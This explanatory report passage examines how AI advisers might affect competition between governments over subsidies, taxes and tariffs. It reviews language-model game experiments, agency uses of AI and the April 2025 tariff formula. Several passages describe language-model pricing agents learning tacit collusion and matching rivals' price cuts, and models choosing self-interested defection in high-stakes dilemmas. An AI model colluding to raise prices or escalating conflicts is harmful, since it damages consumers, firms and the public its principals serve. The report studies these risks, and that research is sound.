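Tariffs are more like taxes than war is, because a country hurt by a rival's move can respond. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that trade with one another for five years. Once a year, they negotiate in ordinary language over tariffs and the share of imports each will buy from the other. The program checks every signed deal, updates the tariffs or shares, and calculates how much trade takes place, given what exporters can supply. Countries can also raise import barriers on their own.

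Each country tries to improve a score that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, its trade balance and its supplies of important goods. One agent controls three countries, and a different type of agent controls the other three. All the language-model agents use GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
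| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| With memory of the current run | 80% | 60.2 |
| With memory, planning and lessons from past results | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues argue that the number of agreements is a poor guide to their value. Their figures support a weaker claim, since the agents rank in the same order by agreements as by score. Still, the two lowest-ranked agents are only five points apart in agreements but almost nine apart in score. Some deals never took effect because their terms were invalid, and others delivered little because the exporter had too little to sell.

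The most elaborate agent also improved with experience. Over 20 five-year runs against the plain language model, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept no memory between runs reached 65.2. But 20 runs cover 100 years of simulated trade policy, far more experience than a real government could give its adviser.

*TradeWar* shows that language models can strike and carry out deals between governments. It does not show whether they restrain tariffs, because Kong and colleagues have no equilibrium to compare the outcome with. The scores in the table are for the countries an agent controls, so part of a gain may come at the expense of the other three.

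### How much depends on the wording?

Wording and context can change a model's choice even when the payoffs stay the same. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario follows one of six standard games, lasts a single round and pairs a model with a copy of itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61 per cent of cases.

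The models chose restraint in only 47 per cent of the scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The rate varied widely by model. Claude 4.5 Opus chose restraint in 98 per cent of these scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. Providers withdrew the last two before the researchers could repeat the tests, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to audit an AI adviser after the event.

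When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made more self-interested choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (a game that ends in disaster if neither side backs down), the share of socially best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points. The drop was 15 to 30 points for several models and close to zero for others, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When given only the payoffs and no story, models in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected, which is the equilibrium choice, about 91 per cent of the time.

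This suggests that an AI tax adviser could give more aggressive advice when it is shown a spreadsheet of revenue forecasts than when it is given a written briefing on the same choice. The scenarios may also exaggerate how much restraint to expect over taxes. Models that reasoned about the common good or safety did better in the scenarios, and a tax cut raises neither concern as strongly as a weapons race does. When states compete for a plant, the firm loses whatever they save by offering less, so a model that counts everyone's welfare has little reason to recommend restraint.

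Cobben and colleagues also tested changes to the rules. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, mutual disasters rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages, as models that expected the other side to give way often pressed ahead.

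A description of its role can influence a model's choices more than the payoffs do. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) had small open models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 scenarios about environmental policy. In 12 of them, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and the government not to regulate. Models given a description of their role's motives almost never reached this equilibrium, even when they were also given every payoff. With the payoffs but no description, the two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90 per cent of cases, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

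This change did not simply make the models better at following incentives. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 96 to 17 per cent in scenarios where the equilibrium was to regulate and produce cleanly. A model introduced as a state's "economic development agency" might therefore behave differently from the same model introduced as a bidder, in ways that are hard to predict. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues for routinely testing for such differences, and one of its examples is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the wording varies but the payoffs stay fixed.

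### Why the results differ from pricing games

Chupilkin's models fought immediately in most games, whereas patient language models in pricing experiments often kept prices high. Part of the difference comes from the payoffs. In the war game, a player that holds back risks the worst possible outcome, and many of the models attacked to avoid it. In the pricing experiments, a seller that charges a high price and is undercut does badly only in that round.

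Governments competing for firms are in a situation closer to the seller's. In both the plant contest and the two-country tax example, a government that holds back and is undercut does little worse than it would under ordinary competition. Trying restraint therefore risks little, so the war results probably overstate how readily AI advisers would turn to all-out competition.

A government can also retaliate. A player in Chupilkin's game cannot do so once the other has attacked, so the only deterrent there is the loss of future peace. In a tax contest, an adviser can recommend responding to a rival's cut the next year and returning to a higher rate later. Language models can learn to respond this way. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes models trained as sellers that, in seven of nine training runs, fully matched a rival's 10 per cent price cut, which made undercutting unprofitable.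 In the two runs where the researchers tried a 10 per cent rise, the models matched that too. This means they were copying their rival, which can deter undercutting without any plan to punish it.

The number of rounds also matters. The scenarios in *GT-HARMBENCH* last one round, so a player cannot affect its rival's later behaviour, and any restraint must come from the model's own values or habits. Pricing experiments last for hundreds of rounds. In Chupilkin's games, most wars began in the first round.

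Evidence is mixed on whether models respond to the expected length of a contest. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99, especially those built to reason at length. But *CoopEval* (2026) found that when the same players met repeatedly, the chance of another round made hardly any difference. The thresholds for restraint assume that players take future rounds into account, so they may be a poor guide to models that do not. Such a model could advise a government to hold back even if that government is too impatient to benefit from it.

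### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares AI advisers' bids for a series of plants with a known equilibrium. A fairly simple experiment could do so. Two models would each advise a different state, and both states would value every plant at 100. The firm would take one sealed offer from each state and choose the larger, and both states would then learn the winning offer. The one-shot equilibrium is just under 100, where neither state gains much. The states' combined gain is largest if both offer nothing, which gives each an expected gain of 50.

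Researchers could then score restraint in the same way as the profit gain in pricing experiments, from zero at the one-shot equilibrium to 100 per cent at the best joint outcome. If the one-shot gain is treated as zero, two states that both stop at 10 score 90 per cent, and two that both stop at 60 score 40 per cent. The experiment would also need a group of people bidding without AI. If they usually stopped at 60 and the models stopped at 90, the models' score of 10 per cent would look like slight restraint, even though they bid much higher than people did.

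Varying the chance of another plant would help show why a model holds back. In theory, two states can sustain offers of 10 only if their discount factor, which rises with that chance, is at least about 0.49. At 0.3, they can sustain almost no restraint. If a model stopped at 10 in both cases, its restraint would come from habit or misunderstanding rather than the threat of retaliation.

Researchers would learn the most by overriding one adviser after offers had settled, for example by making its state offer 20 for a single plant. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this works better with AI than with people because researchers can reset the models to the same point and replay the next few contests with and without the change. A rival that punishes would bid aggressively for a few plants and then lower its offers, while one that copies would move to 20.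 Making the state offer 5 instead would help to tell the two apart, since a copier would lower its offer too and a punisher would have no reason to retaliate.

Existing market experiments suggest further variations to test in a subsidy experiment. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), copies of GPT-4 ran five firms of unequal size. The four largest produced less than the equilibrium amount, which kept prices up, while the smallest, with 5 per cent of the market, produced more. In theory, revenue-seeking governments should show the same pattern, so the states in a subsidy experiment should differ in size too. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages and less under regulatory oversight. Researchers could add messaging and oversight to a subsidy experiment, and vary how they word each adviser's role and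 goal.

The same design would suit taxes, using the two-country model in which the one-shot rate is two-thirds. In both contests, researchers should report the first five or ten rounds separately, because few governments will face the same rivals hundreds of times. Some groups should also have people set the offers after reading a model's recommendation, because the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues showed that a test in which models act for themselves could lead to the wrong conclusion.

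## Where does AI already advise on these contests?

Agencies that compete for investment already use AI, mainly to find promising firms, search records and draft documents. No known public record shows an AI system recommending how much a government should offer a firm. Some companies and their consultants use AI to score and eliminate locations before any government hears of a project.

### Finding firms and writing to them

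UNCTAD's *Artificial intelligence for investment promotion* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, reviews how investment promotion agencies use AI. These public agencies try to attract foreign investors, and they use AI in four ways: to answer routine questions through chatbots, to digest news reports and investor queries, to predict which firms will invest, and to draft proposals and marketing material. The uses do not include deciding how much to offer a firm.

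The predictive programs come closest to advising on strategy. In South Korea, an AI system picks out companies that are likely to invest again. Between 2023 and 2025, 38.5 per cent of those companies did so, compared with a baseline of 17.7 per cent. They might have invested without hearing from the agency, so the figures show that the system predicts well, not that it attracts investment. A government could also use such forecasts to decide what to offer a firm, since it has less reason to pay one that will probably expand anyway, but UNCTAD mentions only their use in choosing which firms to approach.

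These examples come from the leaders in the field. According to ANMT's *Artificial Intelligence for Investment Promotion*, a summary on a French university website, the UNCTAD study drew on interviews with pioneering agencies and on award nominations. Among 76 agencies in the least developed countries and small island states, UNCTAD found visible AI tools at only 13 per cent, and most of those tools were basic chatbots.

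The consultancy TPMA surveyed US organizations that work on economic and workforce development. TPMA's *What an AI Survey Taught Us About AI* reports that 90 per cent already used AI at least occasionally. About 82 per cent used it or planned to use it for research and data analysis, and 74 per cent for marketing. These percentages are rough, because TPMA discarded nearly 43 per cent of the responses as unreliable. "Research and data analysis" is a broad category that could include estimating what a plant is worth to a state.

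### Britain's trade department

The best-documented case that comes close to strategic advice is in Britain, where the Department for Business and Trade both negotiates trade deals and tries to attract foreign investors. *DBT: Redbox* (2025), the department's official transparency record, describes an in-house tool built on a Claude model. About 200 people were trying it in February 2025. Staff could upload documents and ask questions about them. The department says the documents might include trade negotiation strategy and information on companies considering investment.

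The department also says the tool is not designed for planning or decision-making. But it accepts that the tool's answers "may influence and shape the decision-making process" by selecting what officials read. A summary of a negotiating strategy can play down or emphasize a concession without recommending anything.

The tool, since renamed DBT Assist, now has functions for particular jobs. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes one, InvestLens, that gathers intelligence on companies, and reports that the department was working on a "Negotiation Planner for trade precedents". By May 2026, investment advisers could also query the department's records of past dealings with a company and build briefings before a meeting (Mills and Chernbumroong, 2026, *Using single sign-on and MCP to safely connect AI*).

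A tool that finds precedents comes closer to advising on an offer, because a government's past concessions are a natural starting point for its next offer. But none of these accounts mentions using AI to set offers to firms or predict what a rival country will do. *Department for Business and Trade: Artificial Intelligence* (Dearden, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that the department uses AI for help with "initial drafts, summaries, or research" and that a human must review the output. The answer does not include how often reviewers change the output.

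### What American inventories leave out

US federal agencies have to report how they use AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about twice as many as the year before. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) advises the president and Congress on trade, but its *Inventory of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* (2026), one of the shorter lists, includes only off-the-shelf products for tasks such as first drafts, summaries, charts, computer code and travel bookings.

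A "first draft" could be a press release or a memo on tariff strategy, and the inventory does not show which. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows an agency to list a task once, even if many offices do it.

The inventories also omit the most sensitive work, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt and other agencies can leave out national security uses. The Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* (the name follows a September 2026 order to call AI "super intelligence") covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses. A forecast of how another country would respond to a tariff could easily count as sensitive.

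For subsidy bidding, the bigger gap is that these lists are federal, but states and cities make the offers. Local rules on AI also vary. NADO Research Foundation's *AI as a Tool for Economic Development Districts* (2025) notes that no federal standard covers AI in grant applications or government contract work, so regional development bodies must write their own policies.

### Could AI work out what to offer?

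To recommend an offer, an adviser needs an estimate of what the plant is worth to the government. State analysts already make such estimates with conventional economic models. *A Review of the 2024 Roundtable on Evaluating Tax Incentives* (Landers, 2024) describes a meeting where these analysts discussed AI. The main example came from Kansas, where auditors had trained a program on 1,000 unemployment claims to look for fraud among more than a million. Landers had not seen a machine-learning study of an incentive programme, but thought such models might one day predict what a proposed programme would cost and achieve. AI has improved a lot since 2024, and some states may have tried this without publishing the results.

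Access to data may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the software. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Supporting Firms in the Digital Age* (2026) surveyed 50 investment promotion agencies about the digital tools they had adopted by 2021. The median agency had connected 40 per cent of its tools to its own systems, but only 7 per cent to those of other public bodies. Without tax records, an agency's AI would struggle to estimate how much revenue a new plant would bring in.

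Vendors promise more from AI than agencies report doing with it. MEO Advisors' marketing page about New York City's development corporation suggests a system that would predict which companies might move and then "automatically generate a tailored incentive package". Such a system would advise on what to offer, but no evidence has emerged that the corporation uses one. Camoin Associates' *Technology Solutions* advertises AI-powered software for finding prospects and tracking projects, which is closer to current practice.

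### How firms screen locations

Firms and their consultants use AI at an earlier stage. *The RFI Is No Longer the Starting Line* (2026), an article in the site-selection trade magazine Area Development, reports that a consultant might once have spent weeks cutting 200 communities to the 25 or 30 worth contacting, and that AI can do this in hours. The consultant sends out a request for information only after this cut, and that request is often how a community first learns of the project. According to the magazine, consultants now send 25 of these requests in a search where they used to send 50.

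AI tools can also draw on sources that a community doesn't control, such as council minutes, permit records and social media campaigns against new data centres. In the magazine's example, a consultant asks for the top three reasons to eliminate a location. For a medium-sized city in the American West, the answer might be high construction costs, competition for skilled workers and a divided city council.

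Mistakes at this stage are hard for a community to correct because it doesn't know that anyone is considering it. The magazine *Area Development* warns that AI can confuse neighbouring places, give too much weight to recent bad news, or miss a site whose details are in a PDF brochure. Its *How AI Is Reshaping the Way Communities Compete for Investment* (2026) advises communities to seek coverage in the news and trade press, because AI systems rely heavily on them. Some of the competition between governments may therefore shift from subsidies to publicity.

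The article on screening is unsigned and gives no data, so its figures are best read as illustrations. *Why AI Strengthens the Human Side of Site Selection* (Brossoit, 2025) supports the general point with a quote from the consultant Charles Sexton of Strategic Location Advisors, whose team uses AI for "site comparison, data collection and even scoring". Sexton's firm still sends people to inspect the sites, and Brossoit expects people to keep negotiating the deals.

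### Does screening strengthen the firm's position?

Using AI to screen locations saves a firm time, but it lowers the winning bid if it eliminates the winner's strongest rival. Suppose a firm likes three sites equally, and the three states would pay up to 100, 90 and 60 for its plant. In an open auction, the first state wins by paying about 90. If the firm's AI had already eliminated the third state, the price would be the same. If it had eliminated the second by mistake, the first state would pay only about 60.

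A firm can also use screening to learn how badly a government needs the plant. If council minutes show that a town has just lost its largest employer, the firm may hold out for a larger offer even when its other options are poor. The town seldom knows those options, and a consultant using AI can find plausible alternatives in an afternoon. This should favour the firm, but nobody appears to have measured whether firms that screen with AI get larger subsidies.

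With fewer contenders, governments might find it easier to hold back without an agreement. In the earlier example of the repeated plant contest, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.98 among 50 states and 0.96 among 25, so halving the number of contenders makes almost no difference. With three states, the threshold falls to about two-thirds. AI screening would have to reduce the number of serious contenders to a handful to make restraint much easier.

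Subsidies also matter less for places that fail on basic requirements, because a generous offer won't help once the firm has ruled a place out. In Area Development's *40th Annual Corporate and 22nd Annual Consultant Site Selection Survey Results* (2026), 98.5 per cent of consultants rated electric power availability as important, and some described dropping places early because the local utility could not promise supply in time. Incentives still rank near the top of the survey, so they probably matter most among the remaining sites.

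### The tariff formula of April 2025

The best-known suspicion that a government took economic strategy from a chatbot concerns US tariffs. On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on almost all imports and higher "reciprocal" rates for 57 trading partners. CSIS's *“Liberation Day” Tariffs Explained* (2025), from a Washington think tank, notes that analysts had expected the higher rates to match the tariffs and other barriers that each country put on American goods. The administration used a much simpler rule:

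tariff = ½ × (US trade deficit with the country / US imports from the country)

| | US deficit | US imports | Deficit / imports | Tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $235.6 billion | $605.8 billion | 39% | 20% |
| Indonesia | $17.9 billion | $28.1 billion | 64% | 32% |

The official formula also multiplied imports by two numbers: how strongly imports respond to prices, and the share of a tariff that buyers pay. The administration set them at 4 and 0.25, ignoring a minus sign, so they cancelled out. On those assumptions, a 39 per cent tariff would cut imports from the EU by 39 per cent, to about $370 billion, which is what the United States sold to the EU. The full rate would therefore close the trade gap if nothing else changed, and the published rate would close about half of it.

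People soon noticed that chatbots gave similar answers. Dawn's *Trump’s new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT’s* (2025) reports that the technology site The Verge asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for "an easy way" to set tariffs that would bring each trade deficit to zero. All four suggested the same basic calculation, and Grok and Claude also suggested halving the result. All warned of complications, and Gemini explained at length how the approach could backfire.

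No evidence shows that the administration used AI, and The Verge said it did not know. Others went further. Computing ran the headline *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* after a similar test of ChatGPT. Roberts (2025) called AI the "best guess so far" in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*.

The resemblance is weak evidence because anyone looking for an easy rule to eliminate trade deficits might well divide the deficit by imports. Also, The Verge ran its test after the writer James Surowiecki had worked out the rule and posted it online, so a chatbot with web access could have found it there.

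The White House rejected Surowiecki's account. In a post that did not mention AI, its spokesperson Kush Desai wrote that "we literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers" and shared the official formula. Roberts points out that the formula contains no measure of such barriers and reduces to the calculation Surowiecki described.

The rule is seriously flawed as advice in a contest between governments because it doesn't account for retaliation. According to CSIS, within hours China had promised countermeasures and the EU was preparing its own, while Australia, New Zealand and Singapore had ruled them out. The Verge's test also raises the question of what happens when rival governments ask similar chatbots for advice and get nearly the same answer.

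### What nobody has documented

None of these inventories, surveys and official accounts identifies two rival jurisdictions that have used AI to set competing offers, and whether any have is the most important unknown. Enough development agencies now use AI for research that two rivals for the same plant have probably both consulted it about something, but it is not known whether either asked how much to offer or how the other would respond.

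If governments had used AI advice in these contests, existing records would probably not show it. A state may hire a consultant who uses AI to prepare its offer, or an official may type a rival's bid into a chatbot and ask for a counter-offer. Neither use would appear in a federal inventory. Even where officials openly use AI, nobody has published how often they accept its figures unchanged.

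## How could an AI adviser change what a government does?

Without records of governments taking AI advice on their offers, we have to infer its likely effects from theory and experiments. An adviser could change a government's estimate of what a plant is worth, how it responds to rivals, how far ahead it plans, how soon it notices a rival's offer and how quickly it replies. Only some of these changes would encourage restraint.

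### A better estimate of what a plant is worth

States can badly underestimate what their tax breaks will cost. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* reports that Virginia's exemption for data centres cost $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times the initial annual projections. In Illinois, the annual cost rose from $10 million to $370 million over the programme's first four years.

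Benefits are no easier to predict. Good Jobs First's *GJF Data Fuels Research on Bidding for Firms* (2023) notes that suppliers of car parts may settle as far as a day away from the assembly plant, so the state that wins the plant may not get the supplier jobs it expected. Many cost-benefit models also leave out the chance that the firm would have come anyway. A fact sheet from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a study of property tax breaks in Texas which found that only 15 per cent of the firms needed the incentive. If that rate held for a plant worth 100 to the state, an offer would be worth only 15 on average, because the plant would have come without it in 85 cases out of 100.

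More accurate estimates would not always lower bids. Suppose a plant is worth 100 to every state, but each state's estimate is somewhat wrong. In an open auction, the price stops rising when the state with the second-highest estimate drops out.

| States bidding | What they think the plant is worth | Winning offer | Winner's real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 and 115 | 85 | 15 |
| 3 | 85, 100 and 115 | 100 | 0 |
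| 5 | 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 | 115 | −15 |

If every state knew the true value, the bidding would stop at about 100 in all three cases. With good advice, the winner would therefore pay less when five states compete and more when only two do. With two states, the pessimistic state would stay in the auction longer and still gain nothing, so the firm would get the whole benefit of that state's better estimate.

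Most large plants attract several bidders, and Slattery found that even slight over-optimism wipes out the gains from bidding, so better estimates would probably lower offers on balance. But an adviser's estimates depend on figures that often come from people who want the deal. When Caterpillar chose a site in Georgia in 2012, the Atlanta newspaper's report relied on job and revenue estimates from the company and the state's development agency, according to Slattery. An AI system that started from such figures would make an inflated estimate look more rigorous. An AI system might also have missed the data-centre boom, because nothing in these programmes' earlier records resembled it.

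### Working out the best reply

In the earlier example of two countries that each tax 1,000 of capital at 20 per cent, one country gained 9 by cutting its rate by a point. Its best reply to the neighbour's 20 per cent would have been 15 per cent, which brings in 225 and leaves the neighbour with 100. The neighbour's best reply to that is 12.5 per cent, and the next two replies are 11.25 and about 10.6. Each reply closes half of the remaining gap to the equilibrium of 10 per cent, so four well-calculated cuts lower rates nearly as far as ten cuts of one point each.

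Language models can find such equilibria. In single-round tests, the models that Keppo and colleagues used came within 5 per cent of the theoretical price without seeing the demand formula. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) proves that advice can't create a new equilibrium in a contest that happens once, as long as each government has its own adviser. It can only bring governments closer to an equilibrium that already exists. If Ferrari and Ossa are right that the equilibrium for American subsidies is about ten times the current level, moving closer to it would mean much higher spending.

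The calculation depends on how readily capital moves, which nobody knows precisely. If it moves half as readily as the example assumes, a government's best reply to a rival's 20 per cent tax rate is to keep its own at 20, and an adviser that recommended 15 would start a tax war by mistake.

A language model may also consider more than the best immediate reply. Bichler and colleagues note that their models sometimes passed up a profitable price cut because they predicted it would lower the rival's prices later. But models that received only summaries of their own results undercut slow-learning programs whose prices were still high, and earned more than those programs did. An adviser of this kind would tell a government to outbid any neighbour that was slow to react. An AI adviser's recommendation may therefore depend on whether officials ask about one plant or all future plants.

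### How far ahead the adviser plans

In the plant example, a patient state's discount factor of 0.77 was high enough to sustain a truce between two states. The truce failed when the governor had a 50 per cent chance of being in office for the next contest, which cut the factor to 0.39. To sustain the truce, the governor would need at least a 64 per cent chance of still being in office.

The same adviser could recommend restraint when asked what is best for the state in the long run, and a higher offer when asked what is best for the current administration. Keppo and colleagues wrote the planning horizon into each model's goal and found that prices rose steadily as the horizon lengthened.

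Term length affects how real governments manage their budgets. *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) studied US states that moved their governors from two-year to four-year terms. The longer terms lowered state spending and revenue by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, mainly where the governor expected a close next election. The study looked at whole budgets rather than bids for individual plants.

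Slattery found that governors who can run for re-election offer larger subsidies than governors at their term limit, and are more likely to win the contest. On this theory, governors at their term limit should bid hardest, because they have the least reason to protect a truce. Governors who can run again seem to care more about the votes a plant would win them than about keeping future subsidies low, perhaps because there is no truce to protect. An instruction to help the governor win re-election could therefore raise offers even if it made the adviser plan further ahead.

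It is also unclear whether a model would consider the horizon at all. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, did not respond to changes in the chance that a game would continue, although this chance is the strongest influence on cooperation between people. *CoopEval* found much the same with newer models. Keppo and colleagues may have got a clearer response because they made the horizon part of the goal rather than one fact among many.

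### Noticing that a rival has broken the truce

A government can't punish a higher offer that it hasn't noticed. In the plant example, a state that secretly offers 11 gains 89 from the first plant. If its rival fails to notice until after the second, it gains 89 again. Holding back is then the better choice only if

45 / (1 − δ) ≥ 89 + 89 × δ

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.70, up from 0.49. If the rival notices only after the third plant, the state gains 89 three times and the threshold rises to 0.79, which is too high for the state with a factor of 0.77.

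An adviser that found out about rivals' offers sooner would help governments sustain restraint. AI systems can already search budgets, council minutes and press releases across many states at once. The direction of this effect is clearer than for any other change an adviser could make, and it fits the pricing experiments, where hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered prices.

But the important figures may not be public. Kentucky offered Hyundai at least $123 million in state tax incentives and $30 million in site improvements in 2002, but never released the local part of its offer. Secrecy is now common in deals for data centres. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*.

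An adviser might instead try to infer a breach from its own state's losses. If both states stop at 10, each should win half the time. Its state would then have only about a 3 per cent chance of losing five contests in a row, so such a run would be suspicious. But with one plant every five years, collecting that evidence would take 25 years.

Some of this secrecy may end. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned agencies under his control from signing non-disclosure agreements on data-centre projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against such agreements, but only Delaware's had passed the legislature by late August, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Campaigners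 want residents to know what their governments are giving away. If they succeed, rival governments and their advisers will know too, and will find a truce easier to police.

### Answering faster

A faster competitor can restrain a rival even if the rival never thinks ahead. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model two sellers, only one of which has pricing software. The slower seller sets its price once per period and cares only about that period's profit, so ordinary collusion is impossible. The faster seller commits to a rule that starts with a high price and quickly undercuts the rival if the rival's price is too low. The slower seller then earns more by keeping its price high. The faster seller can therefore raise both prices without any cooperation, and it sometimes earns more than its share would be if the two colluded.

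A similar rule could work for taxes. Suppose the two countries both charge 20 per cent, and one has a law that automatically matches any cut by the other. If the other country cuts its rate to 19, it collects 209 a year until the match and 190 a year afterwards, compared with 200 if it leaves the rate alone. Assuming that capital moves at once, a match within six months makes any cut unprofitable, even for a government that cares only about the current year. Such a law might therefore sustain a truce between two governors who are too short-sighted to keep one through patience.

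However, the rule has to be binding, and an AI adviser only helps a government respond faster. Sellers in Brown and MacKay's model are committed to their pricing rules because they seldom change their software. A legislature can always decline to match a tax cut, and its neighbour knows this. Few governments are likely to let their tax rate follow a rival's automatically, so this route to restraint is the most speculative of the five.

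In an auction for a plant, faster replies could instead drive up the price. Bidding for Hyundai took months. Suppose two states take turns bidding, starting at 10 and raising the offer by 10 each time. If each reply takes two weeks and the firm must decide after ten weeks, the bidding ends at 60. If each reply takes a day, the bidding reaches 100 in nine days. Lack of time may help keep offers down today, and an adviser that drafts a counter-offer overnight would remove that limit.

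Fast replies would encourage states to hold back only if each expected the other to match any increase before the firm signed. Governments have less settled expectations of this kind than sellers who meet every day.

### How well does the comparison with pricing hold?

Sellers in the pricing experiments face the same rivals for hundreds of rounds. Slattery's data contain 396 deals over 16 years, and the 50 states form 1,225 pairs. If the winners and runners-up had been spread evenly, each pair of states would have met as finalists about once every 50 years.

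In reality, some states compete against each other much more often, but the opponent still changes from one contest to the next. Alabama beat Kentucky for Hyundai, lost Nissan to Mississippi and lost Volkswagen to Tennessee. If Alabama had broken a truce in the Hyundai contest, Kentucky could have punished it only in later contests that both states entered.

There are also often too many bidders for a truce. In five deals that Slattery uses as examples, two to 12 sites competed. Under the assumptions of the plant example, restraint requires a discount factor of 0.83 among six states and 0.92 among 12, both above the patient state's 0.77.

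Differences between the sites make undercutting less tempting than the plant example suggests, because an offer of 11 would seldom beat an offer of 10 so reliably. When Amazon chose locations for its second headquarters, several cities offered more than the winners did, according to Microeconomic Insights. The same differences also weaken punishment, because a firm may ignore even a generous offer from a place that doesn't suit it.

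#### Governors don't bid like firms

A seller wants profit, and its pricing software is designed to increase it. A governor bidding for a firm also wants credit for winning it. In a survey of voters in five states with recent subsidy deals, Slattery found that people were twice as likely to know how many jobs a firm had promised as how much the state had paid. Governors raised subsidy spending before elections, but were no more likely then to raise spending on other job programmes that gave better value for money.

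Suppose a governor counts only half of each dollar spent, because voters hardly notice the cost. The governor would then bid up to 200 for a plant worth 100 to residents. If both governors think this way, the patience they need to keep their offers low hardly changes, since a low offer saves them less but a bidding war also costs them less. But the public loses more if restraint fails, because the states would then pay twice what the plant is worth to residents. An AI adviser that correctly valued the plant at 100 would be estimating its worth to residents, when these governors want to know how much to bid for their own benefit.

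#### The firm is a player too

Customers in the pricing experiments are computer programs that buy at the lowest price or follow a fixed formula, but a firm looking for a site can design the contest. It chooses which states to invite and what to tell each of them, and it can combine projects into a bigger prize. Suppose a firm plans two plants, each worth 100 to a state. If it awards them separately, two states can keep their offers at 10 per plant with a discount factor of 0.49. If it awards both to a single winner, and the states would normally stop at 20 for the pair, a state that offers 21 gains 179 instead of an expected 90, so holding back requires a discount factor of 0.66.

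The firm could also exploit predictable advice. If a model always recommended beating the last reported offer, the firm could exaggerate its other offers to get a larger subsidy. In the pricing experiments, no buyers were trying to break up the collusion, so AI advisers would probably hold down subsidies less well than those results suggest.

### What a model can learn from text

The small number of contests does not necessarily rule out learned coordination by language models. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, but they learn only from experience. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* explains that a language model is already trained on a broad range of text and can take on a new task without costly training for that particular market.

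An official can also give the model a file on the rival state, including how that state reacted when it last lost a plant. The model can then recommend a low offer in the first contest to avoid provoking the rival in the next one. Bichler and colleagues found that ordinary language models did well in unfamiliar pricing markets without special training in pricing decisions.

Both states must understand why restraint benefits them, and they must also settle on the same restrained offer. Without many rounds to find that offer by trial and error, they would need an obvious figure to agree on, which might be a round number or the cost per job in the last deal they both read about. Nobody has tested whether advisers to rival governments would converge on such a figure.

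Models also don't reliably start out cooperative. In two of the games in *CoopEval*, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B often defected in the first round even though they had been told the game would repeat. Training text gives a model what it needs to coordinate within a few rounds, but it contains just as much advice on how to beat a competitor.

### Do people follow the advice?

An AI adviser can change what a government does only by influencing an official. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students and other volunteers played for small sums and weren't accountable to anyone.

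In Hunold and Werner's experiment, sellers who received a shared price recommendation most often charged exactly that price. But enough of them departed from it that raising the recommendation by 1 raised a seller's price by only 0.2 to 0.57. If officials responded to advice at the same rate, an adviser that told them to cut an offer from 60 to 10 would bring it down to between about 32 and 50.

The participants charged 3.55 less on average than the program recommended when it recommended the top price of 10, and 1.77 more when it recommended a lower price as punishment. Officials who behaved like this would offer a firm more than a restrained adviser suggested, and would punish a rival less severely than the adviser suggested.

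#### How a cautious override can prolong a price war

The experiment by Normann and colleagues shows how such adjustments can make a truce harder to restore. At the start of each game, participants chose whether to use the program. When they could override its prices, they were 29 percentage points more likely to accept it, and both sellers took the advice in 62 to 72 per cent of markets.

When a seller undercut the top price of 4, the program recommended that its users charge 1. It would recommend 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. If everyone had followed the advice apart from occasional mistakes, each punishment would have lasted about one round. But in 32 to 43 per cent of the cases where the program recommended 1, participants charged more. Some may have been trying to end the punishment, but each higher price delayed the program's return to 4. Punishments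 lasted almost two rounds on average, and the longest lasted 21. When the program did recommend 4 again, most participants didn't follow it at the first opportunity.

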